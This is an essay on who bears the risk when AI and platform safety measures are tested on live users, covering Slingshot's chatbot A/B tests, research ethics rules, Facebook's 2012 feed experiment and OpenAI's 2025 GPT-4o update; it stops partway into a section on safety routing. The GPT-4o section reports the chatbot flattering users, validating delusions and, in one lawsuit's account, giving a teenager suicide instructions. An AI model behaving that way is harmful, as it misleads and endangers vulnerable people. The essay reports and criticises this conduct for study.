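# Who bears the cost when AI safety is tested on live users

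## What a live safety test is and whom it can hurt

AI companies learn some things about safety only by testing changes on people who already use their services. In July 2025 Google, the maker of the Gemini chatbot, was preparing software to estimate which users were under 18 and give them a more restricted version of its products. In *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, Google vice president Mindy Brooks (2025) announced that the software would go first to "a small set of users in the U.S." and that the company would monitor the results before releasing it more widely. YouTube, which Google owns, announced the same plan for its viewers. If such software misjudges a user's age, an adult can lose features or a child can miss out on the extra protection.

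In a live test, someone tries out a change, a safeguard or a whole system on a service, or in a place, that real people are using. AI companies run live tests, and so do social networks, driverless-car companies, hospitals and medical researchers. In all these fields, people dispute who should bear the risk, whether they must agree to it first, and who pays when something goes wrong.

Some safety questions can be answered without testing on the public. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that helps the chatbot notice signs of danger that build up slowly. Safe responses improved by 50 percent in long artificial conversations about suicide and self-harm, and measuring this did not require anyone in distress to talk to the weaker version. But artificial conversations can miss what real ones contain, which is the main reason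 for testing live.

### Kinds of live test

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a service, or sometimes more, and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, ran eight rounds of such tests. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to study past conversations and write new versions of Ash's system prompt, the standing instructions that set its conversational style and safety procedures. Clinical experts reviewed every candidate. Real users then got either the existing prompt or one of up to three candidates for about 48 hours. Slingshot kept the candidate that brought the most users back the next day, provided it did no worse on separate checks for safety violations and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).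 If no candidate beat the existing prompt, Slingshot kept that prompt.

Over the eight rounds, next-day return rose by an estimated 13.2 percent. The raw figure was 29.4 percent, but picking the winner of each round exaggerates its lead, so the estimate corrects for that. Only two of the eight rounds gave a clear result on their own.

The control group in an experiment is the people who do not get the change. When the change is a safeguard, they go without it until the test ends. Keeping a control group for longer gives a cleaner measurement but leaves its members unprotected for longer. Slingshot kept no lasting control group because its policy forbids keeping live users on a prompt that the company strongly believes to be worse. As a result, Zhu and colleagues had to estimate the total effect by chaining together eight short comparisons, whereas one long comparison would have measured it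 directly.

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Google released its age software this way. The method limits the damage from a bad change, but it exposes the first users to faults so that later users can avoid them. It also gives weaker evidence than an A/B test unless the company compares the early users with a similar group who don't have the change.

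An unannounced drill stages an emergency without warning the people who must respond to it. These drills range from mild, such as a company sending its employees fake phishing emails, to severe, such as a hospital simulating an armed attack. A drill measures real reactions only if people believe the emergency is real, and that belief can also hurt them.

In the newest kind of live safety test, evaluators run an AI agent on the open web to see what it does on real websites, where its actions have real effects. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing sites, filling in forms and sending messages. The people who run the websites may have no connection with the company doing the test.

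### Experiment or ordinary release

Slingshot's A/B tests were plainly experiments, designed to answer a question. Many releases are harder to classify. In January 2026 OpenAI began applying its age-prediction system to ChatGPT's consumer accounts, using signals such as the age of the account, the hours when someone is active and the age the user has stated. OpenAI presented the release as a safety measure for teenagers, and it was also collecting evidence on whether the measure worked. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the release "helps us learn which signals improve accuracy". An adult whom the system wrongly places in the under-18 version can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

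A company's wording does little to show whether it is running a live test. OpenAI said it was "rolling out" age prediction. A few months earlier, its head of ChatGPT had written of "testing" a system that moves sensitive conversations to a different model, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The two are much the same for users, because in both cases an unproven system changes the service and the company studies what happens.

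The best-known attempt to draw the line between practice and research comes from medicine. In April 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, a short statement of principles for research on people (full text in *Read the Belmont Report*, US Department of Health and Human Services). The commission defined practice as action designed solely to improve the well-being of a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. It said that a new or untested procedure does not count as research merely because people call it "experimental", but that radically new procedures should be studied in formal research early on, and that an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

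These definitions depend on an activity's purpose. A software company usually wants to protect users, keep them and learn from them all at once, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose came first. The commission declined to settle the matter for what it called social experimentation and left it to a successor.

Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), wants a much wider definition. Software companies have moved from finished releases to a "continual beta", in which they adjust an unfinished product as they watch people use it. Taylor regards the public release of generative AI as an experiment on society that its subjects often cannot see and whose possible harms no formal body weighs. But a definition this wide covers nearly every software update, including urgent repairs. If a company had to wait for approval before each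 update, it would leave known faults in place.

Under the narrow definition, a company that gives a new safeguard to a random half of its users is running an experiment. If it gives the same safeguard to everyone at once, it is releasing a product, even though it exposes twice as many people and learns less. This classification strongly affects which rules apply, but it is a poor guide to who might get hurt.

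### Who can pay, and in what form

Users who get the change are the most obvious group at risk. The new version may be worse than the old one, or it may work well for most people but badly for a few. Slingshot guarded against this with monitoring that automatically withdraws a prompt if Ash starts to handle crises less well.

Users who do not get the change can also be harmed if it turns out to be a good one. Their losses are easy to overlook because their service stays the same. A user in the control group who comes to harm looks like any other harmed user, and only comparing the groups shows that the safeguard might have helped.

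Bystanders are people whom a test can affect even though they do not use the service, such as a pedestrian near a driverless car or a website owner whose forms an AI agent fills in. They usually get no notice and cannot opt out by closing an account. A test can also hurt staff, both those who run it and those who clean up after it. A nurse may mistake a drill for a real attack, or an engineer may spend a weekend undoing what an agent did.

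The harms range from physical injury and distress to loss of service, time and trust. The Belmont Report similarly lists physical, psychological, legal, social and economic harm. An adult who must send a selfie to get back into an account loses a few minutes and some privacy. This harm is small for one person, but a large service can impose it on a great many people. Lost trust has effects beyond the test, since people who have lived through one false alarm may be slower to act on the next.

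Nobody has a good count of these costs for chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists independent safety testing and incident reporting among the things commercial chatbots currently lack. A company may know how many users its test affected when the users and everyone else do not.

### The ethical baseline

A 1974 law created the Belmont commission, and the Tuskegee syphilis study influenced its work. Researchers in that study observed poor Black men in rural Alabama with untreated syphilis, and withheld effective treatment from them long after it became generally available so as not to interrupt the project. The study is the extreme case of a group going without protection for the sake of a measurement. The commission set out three principles.

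Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and protecting those whose capacity to choose is limited. In research, this requires informed consent. People must agree freely, after learning and understanding what will happen, what the risks are and that they may leave. The commission thought a volunteer might want to know considerably more than a patient, since the volunteer does not need the procedure. People have long disputed whether clicking to accept a website's terms of service can amount to this kind of consent.

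Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing net benefit. Researchers should limit risks to those the study needs and ask whether it needs human subjects at all. A company would violate this principle if it tested on live users when artificial conversations could answer its question.

Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate. A company's own users are about as easy to reach as subjects can be. But the commission allowed research on an already burdened group when the research bears directly on that group's condition. Slingshot could fairly cite this exception, since the people who talk to Ash are the ones who stand to gain if it improves.

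Full disclosure in advance would ruin some studies, just as it would ruin a surprise drill. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: it must be truly necessary, any undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and researchers must have an adequate plan for debriefing people where appropriate. Debriefing means telling people afterwards that the test took place and what the researchers did. The commission also warned researchers not to confuse disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

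In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines "minimal risk" as expected harm or discomfort no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition leaves unclear whose daily life counts. A wording change that is trivial for most chatbot users may not be for someone thinking about suicide.

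Medical researchers add a further condition, equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which version in an experiment is better for the people who get it. If experts already know, researchers who assign participants at random are knowingly giving some of them the worse version. Slingshot's rule against keeping users on a prompt it believes to be worse applies this principle, but its tests mainly measured whether users came back, and a user can come back to a chatbot that is doing them no good. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues more generally that this kind of testing pushes chatbots towards retaining users. Zhu and colleagues reply that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement in depression scores, though they concede that return visits are a stand-in for the outcomes they care about. The link could also run the other way, if people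 who are getting better are more inclined to keep using the app.

### What the US Common Rule covers

Ethics review means that a committee independent of the researchers approves a study before it starts. Under American law, this committee is an institutional review board. It has at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution and at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. Nobody with a conflicting interest in a project may take part in reviewing it.

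The main US law on the subject is the Common Rule. HHS based its regulations largely on the Belmont Report, and the rule is called "common" because 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same core rules in 1991. It applies to research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. "Research" here means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge.

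Most company testing falls outside the rules on both counts. A chatbot company that tests a safeguard with its own money, on its own service, normally has no federal agency behind the work. It can also argue that it is trying to improve one product, not produce general knowledge. Publishing the results weakens that argument but does not make the work federally backed.

The rule also allows a review board to waive consent entirely if the study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. The researchers must inform people afterwards where appropriate. Many undisclosed A/B tests could probably meet these conditions if a company asked a board for a waiver.

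Slingshot submitted its study to an outside review board, which found it exempt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the exemption covers secondary research on information about people, where the investigators keep no readily identifying details and do not contact anyone. That fits the analysis of stored conversations, but it fits less well with giving a vulnerable person one of several prompts at random, unless the random assignment counts as ordinary business and only the later analysis counts as research. Zhu and colleagues thank the users who opted in to provide data, but agreeing to share data is narrower than agreeing to try an unproven prompt.

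Bystanders have the least protection. A review board approves a study after weighing the risks to its subjects, and a subject is a living person about whom the investigator obtains information. The Common Rule mentions other people mainly in a duty to report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", which applies after a problem has arisen. A pedestrian in front of a test car, or the owner of a website that an AI agent has damaged, would usually not count as a research subject, even if the Common Rule covered the test.

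## Facebook's 2012 News Feed experiment and the dispute over consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what hundreds of thousands of its users saw to test whether their friends' moods affected their own. It did not tell them then or afterwards. The public learned of the test in June 2014, when *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) appeared in the journal Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student at the time of the study. The outcry began a long dispute over whether a company needs its users' consent to run an A/B test on them.

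### The experiment

People's friends on Facebook post more than anyone can read, so the company's software chooses which posts appear in each user's News Feed. Kramer and colleagues changed this selection process for 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software omitted each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user's ID number. Omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and the experiment did not affect private messages.

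Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiment needed two control groups because about 47 percent of all posts contained a positive word and only 22 percent contained a negative one, so filtering out positive posts removed many more posts.

A program sorted the posts by looking for words on fixed lists, so no researcher read anyone's text. The researchers used the same lists to measure what the users themselves wrote that week, totaling more than 3 million posts and 122 million words.

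The effects were tiny. For every 10,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones. The largest of these differences was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one person. The change in how much people wrote was larger, with those who saw fewer positive posts writing about 3 percent fewer words.

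Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through text alone. But they measured word choice, which is an uncertain guide to mood. A word counter scores "not happy" as positive, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may write more soberly out of tact. The researchers argued in the paper that imitation could not fully explain the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive ones. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a few people, such as users with depression, and the researchers did not report checking for this.

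The effect was small, but Kramer and colleagues argued that even small effects mattered at Facebook's scale, where they could mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They also suggested that the findings were important for public health. These arguments make it harder to defend the experiment as harmless. If they were right, the people whose feeds were made gloomier had some claim to know about it.

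### Consent through terms of service

Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in a single sentence. They said that because no researcher saw any text, the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which all users agree when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". This reasoning conflates privacy with consent, because keeping researchers from reading users' posts protects their privacy but does not tell them that someone is about to change what they see.

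The policy's wording was weak support for the claim that users had consented. Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* that the company added the word "research" only after the experiment. Facebook answered that users had consented whether or not the policy contained the word. Either way, the policy covered how Facebook could use information about its users and did not mention altering their feeds to study their emotions.

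James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, made the fullest case against the experiment. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he objected that academics who do such work at a university typically need informed consent and a review board's approval, while Facebook and the academics working with it had neither. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, users had no chance to opt out of the experiment, Facebook did not debrief them, and it included minors without asking their parents.

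Someone who opens a Facebook account agrees to a service whose software selects posts and keeps changing. That agreement may be enough for a new layout, but it falls well short of informed consent as the Belmont Report describes it.

### Who reviewed the study

The parties involved gave accounts of the ethics review that are hard to reconcile. Grimmelmann collected them in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on his blog, The Laboratorium. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never user data. Cornell's review board therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that the study needed no review. Yet the published article credits all three authors with designing the research.

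Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the article for PNAS, said the authors had told her that their university's board had approved the study because Facebook filters feeds all the time and the data already existed. Fiske was worried about the ethics herself but felt that the journal should not second-guess a university's board. The journal thus relied on Cornell, but Cornell had decided that the experiment was Facebook's business, and Facebook had no independent board of the kind the Common Rule requires.

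Cornell's decision may still have been correct under the rules. VentureBeat reported that Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who became the experiment's best-known defender, agreed that federal policy did not require the university's board to review it. Grimmelmann thinks that is the problem, and he uses the term "IRB laundering" (IRB stands for institutional review board) for when a regulated institution passes enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and consent. If universities can do this freely, their rules apply only when they choose to do the hands-on work themselves.

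In July 2014 Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, attached a formal warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, to the article. He noted that PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when it collected the data. He defended the decision to publish, but wrote that it was "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the article.

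Grimmelmann proposed extending the Common Rule to companies' research on social media users and argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat undisclosed experiments as a deceptive trade practice. According to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*, he and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry also told Maryland's attorney general that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken federal and state law. Both companies denied it. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that this reading of the law could make very basic product changes illegal in many industries. The objection has merit because a rule covering every change to a website would be unworkable, but a narrower rule could cover only experiments on, for example, users' emotions or health.

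danah boyd, a researcher who studies technology and society, thought that this whole debate about boards and consent forms missed what had upset people. In *Untangling research and practice* (2016), boyd argued that the anger came from a growing discomfort with what companies do with data every day, and that ethical standards should cover corporate practice and research alike. Facebook arranges people's feeds for its own purposes all the time and publishes almost none of what it learns. Stricter rules for published research would leave that untouched and would give companies a reason to publish less.

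### The A/B illusion

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) starts from the same everyday practice and argues in favor of experiments. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of being more suspicious of randomly assigning people to one of two versions than of imposing one of them, untested, on everybody.

Meyer explains the idea with an example from an op-ed she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, which she discusses at length in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015). The head of a company worries that some employees are saving too little for retirement. She suspects that they would save more if the yearly letter about the company's savings plan told them how much colleagues their age save. She could add this information to every letter or to none, and nobody would expect her to ask permission either way. Suppose she instead sends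 each version to a random half of the staff. Each employee gets a letter that she could have sent to everyone without asking, and she finds out which one works. Telling the staff in advance would change their behavior and spoil the result.

Meyer thinks the same reasoning applies to Facebook. The company had introduced the News Feed without knowing how it affected people, and by 2012 outside researchers disagreed about its effects. Some thought friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives. Others thought gloomy posts brought users down, that the effect depended on the person, or that there was no effect. Only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question. Meyer argues that a company with evidence that its product might be hurting people would be shirking its responsibility and exploiting its users if it declined to find out.

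Meyer limits her argument to experiments that meet three conditions, which its critics often overlook. The experiment must be low-risk. It must study how a practice affects the people subject to it, so that those who bear the risk also stand to benefit. And researchers may skip consent only if asking for it would ruin the data, not because asking is inconvenient. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money from customers, and Meyer's conditions exclude such tests.

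She still thinks that Facebook and Cornell should have voluntarily sought ethics review and debriefed the users. She writes that if researchers do not let people weigh the risks for themselves, someone less invested in the study should weigh them. She acknowledges that review boards sometimes approve bad studies and block good ones, but she thinks a board with outside members has a significant advantage over one made up of company insiders. A company that gets an important result from such a test and changes nothing may also have a duty to tell its users what it found.

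Meyer's argument is strong when either version would be acceptable if everyone received it, as is clearly true of the retirement letters. The Facebook experiment is a harder case, because many people would object if the company hid most of their friends' cheerful posts from all its users without giving a reason. A defender can answer that Facebook's software already hid a great many posts, using criteria no user had seen, and that nobody had asked users to consent to that either. This answer works better as a criticism of the ordinary feed than as a justification for the altered one.

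### Do people object to experiments as such?

If the A/B illusion is real, people should accept giving everyone version A or giving everyone version B, but reject a test that compares the two. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Most were Americans recruited online, and some were staff of a large US health system. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

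In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. The director either prints a list of the precautions on doctors' badges, hangs it on posters, or runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. On average, people rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74. Healthcare workers later reacted similarly.

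A further 2,270 people rated decisions from seven other areas. The table shows the percentage who called each one inappropriate.

| Scenario | Policy A for all | Policy B for all | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Driverless-car design | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 |
| Poverty relief | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 |
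| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

The experiment drew the most objections every time, although the ratings for basic income barely differed. The researchers also asked people to explain their ratings and analyzed the answers from four of the studies. Among those who had read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who had read about a policy made that complaint, though nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

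Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, who study consumer behavior and decision-making, think there is a simpler explanation for why people object to experiments. *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) illustrates it with two desserts. If 30 percent of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30 percent cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30 percent. An experiment that assigns the desserts at random is a problem for 60 percent, because anyone in either group might get the one they cannot eat, even if none of them object to experiments themselves.

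The figures in the table fit this account well. In six of the seven scenarios, the combined objectors to the two policies outnumber the objectors to the experiment, and for poverty relief they fall short by only 0.3 percentage points. But adding them together assumes that nobody objects to both policies, so the total is the most this explanation could account for. To allow for overlap, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario, then used their answers to estimate how each original participant would have rated whichever policy they thought worse. These estimates averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared.

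*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies in which people who accepted every policy in a corporate experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. On this view, people were angry about what Facebook and OkCupid did to them. OkCupid had told some pairs that they were good matches when its software had predicted the opposite, and people would resent that lie whether or not it was part of an experiment.

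The re-analysis left out the hospital checklists and a scenario about blood pressure drugs, which had shown the biggest effects. Dietvorst and colleagues thought both were unfair comparisons. In the checklist scenario, the hospital director who runs an experiment knows of two measures that might save lives but gives each patient only one, for no stated reason. A doctor who tests two blood pressure drugs on patients reveals that he does not know which is better, and may be breaking the law.

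Meyer's group responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) by showing all three decisions to each of 1,955 people and comparing each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the worse policy. The experiment still scored lower on average in four of five scenarios, all except driverless-car design. Across all five, 24 percent of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert explanation cannot account for. Of the three options, 44 percent ranked the experiment worst and 37 percent ranked it best.

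Later replications have not settled the matter. Nina Mažar and two colleagues at Aarhus University ran new studies, and Mažar (2023) presented their paper, *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, at a seminar in Toulouse. They found the aversion only when they directly repeated one of the original studies, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the new studies differed from the old ones in too many ways. For example, they said, participants had to read long descriptions of hospitals and rate each on six dimensions, and may have stopped paying attention. Briscese and List (2026) have published a plan for a survey of policymakers that will try to separate a dislike of evaluation from doubts about a study's reliability, and will include a choice with real stakes.

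On the best reading of this evidence, a sizable minority dislikes some experiments simply because they are experiments, and the size of that minority depends heavily on the scenario and on how the researchers describe it. Almost all of the evidence concerns hypothetical cases in which the participants had nothing to lose.

It also cannot show who is right. Someone who demands consent for an experiment but not for an untested policy is inconsistent, and could resolve this either by dropping the objection to the experiment or by demanding a say over the policy too. Meyer and colleagues concede that demanding a say over the policy is often perfectly reasonable.

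### When one version may be harmful

The case for testing without consent depends on equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which of the two versions is better for users. Safety tests often don't meet this condition, since a company usually tests a safeguard because it suspects that users are at risk without one.

In Facebook's case, there were two opposing suspicions about how cheerful posts affected users. If the posts made people feel inadequate, the ordinary feed was harming users, and those who saw fewer of them were better off. If moods were contagious, those same users were worse off. Because there was respectable evidence for both, Meyer's argument for running some experiment holds up well, but it does not excuse the lack of review and debriefing, or the inclusion of minors.

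When the evidence mainly suggests that a practice is harmful, a company that is free to stop it cannot justify a test by saying that it would otherwise have carried on. Suppose a company suspects that its current version is harming people and has an alternative ready. Giving half the users the alternative protects more people than doing nothing, but it keeps the other half in danger for longer than withdrawing the current version at once would. Meyer recognizes this third option. If Facebook were tilting its feed to swing an election, she writes, the right response would be to stop, not to measure how well the tilt worked.

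Withdrawing a version has drawbacks too, because the suspicion may be mistaken and the replacement may be worse. That is an argument for a short test on few people, with a rule for ending it early. Meyer herself favors small trials before general release for some kinds of product, and cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of what can happen without them.

The case for skipping consent also weakens as the suspicion of harm grows, because Meyer limits it to low-risk tests. Her defenders could say that users who stay on the existing version face no new risk. This is true only if the company would have kept that version anyway, which outsiders cannot check. Consent may also be more practical than companies suggest. In 2024 researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 participants on the social network X for ten days, without needing the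 platform's cooperation. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, which makes such a study somewhat less realistic, but researchers can at least tell them what they are joining.

### The DETOUR Act

In April 2019 US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. It would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent. Companies would also have needed an independent review board and would have had to tell users regularly about certain experiments. Congress did not pass the bill or the later versions introduced in 2021 and 2023.

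The DETOUR Act would clearly have covered the News Feed experiment. Depending on how regulators read the word "behavioral", it could also have covered a chatbot company that gives a new suicide-prevention safeguard to a random half of its users. The company could have avoided asking for consent by skipping the experiment and releasing the untested safeguard to everyone, so the bill would have written into law the asymmetry that Meyer criticizes.

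## Two live tests on ChatGPT users in 2025

OpenAI ran two live tests in 2025 that ChatGPT users noticed and resented. In April it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In September it began testing a safeguard that moved emotional messages to a different model. The stakes were higher than in Facebook's experiment, which had barely changed what people wrote, because some of the people in these tests were talking to ChatGPT about suicide.

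### How the April update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the failure. To train a chatbot, engineers have it write answers, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

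OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new version. The offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health.

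Expert testers also talked to the new version, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and some testers were more worried about a change in tone. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, not just a vague unease.

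The last step was an A/B test on a small number of users. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and how much people use the service. Four employees told the Times that users preferred answers from the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

OpenAI released the new version because its metrics were good, despite some experts' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly posted examples of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

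### Why the A/B test missed the problem

The A/B test correctly showed that users preferred HH. But OpenAI was using approval as a stand-in for whether the model was good for people, and flattery raises approval whether or not it does them good. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up and return the next day, so the harm is recorded as a success. A larger test would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

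The test could also miss the same problems as the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to judge the result. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The company had another reason to be wary of counting return visits. In fall 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence of benefit, though the study does not show that heavy use harmed anyone, since unhappy people may use the chatbot more.

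An A/B test can detect harmful flattery if it measures sycophancy. OpenAI could have had clinicians or a separate model score conversations from both groups for it, much as Slingshot checks new versions of Ash. A crude test could still miss subtle flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that training a model against sycophancy might only teach it to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious".

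The release did more damage than the experiment. The A/B test exposed a small number of people to HH, and OpenAI then released it to everyone within two days, which left little time to notice trouble. Meyer's complaint about the A/B illusion applies here, since a longer and better-designed test on a few people would have been safer than the launch. But the A/B test also gave OpenAI false confidence, and OpenAI might otherwise have listened to its own experts.

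### Who was exposed, and what harm followed

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little. On the day OpenAI completed the release, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users therefore had no reason to be more skeptical of the chatbot's advice than they had been the week before. Many were asking it for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI says had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

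The rollback did not end the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Altman also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

OpenAI acknowledges that the April update validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. In one case the chatbot told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The count is not limited to the few days when HH was live, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it. OpenAI could not easily count the victims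 itself because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The lawsuits seek to hold the company responsible. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life on April 11. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but that it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its last messages. His parents filed a wrongful-death suit in August. The HH update played no part in his death, because OpenAI released it two weeks later. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026), an Italian magazine report, describes the suit as bringing chatbot flattery before a jury.

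Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a boy, four of whom had died by suicide. Ortutay (2025) of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* that some of the claims concern people with no earlier mental-health problems. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 came too early, despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

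The litigation grew in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight US states sued the same month, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A win for any of these plaintiffs would establish something about how OpenAI designed and sold its chatbot, but not necessarily that the April update hurt anyone.

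### The safety routing test

On September 2, 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI described a new safeguard in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses a model to answer each request. OpenAI said it would "soon" use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The router would do this even if the user had picked a different model.

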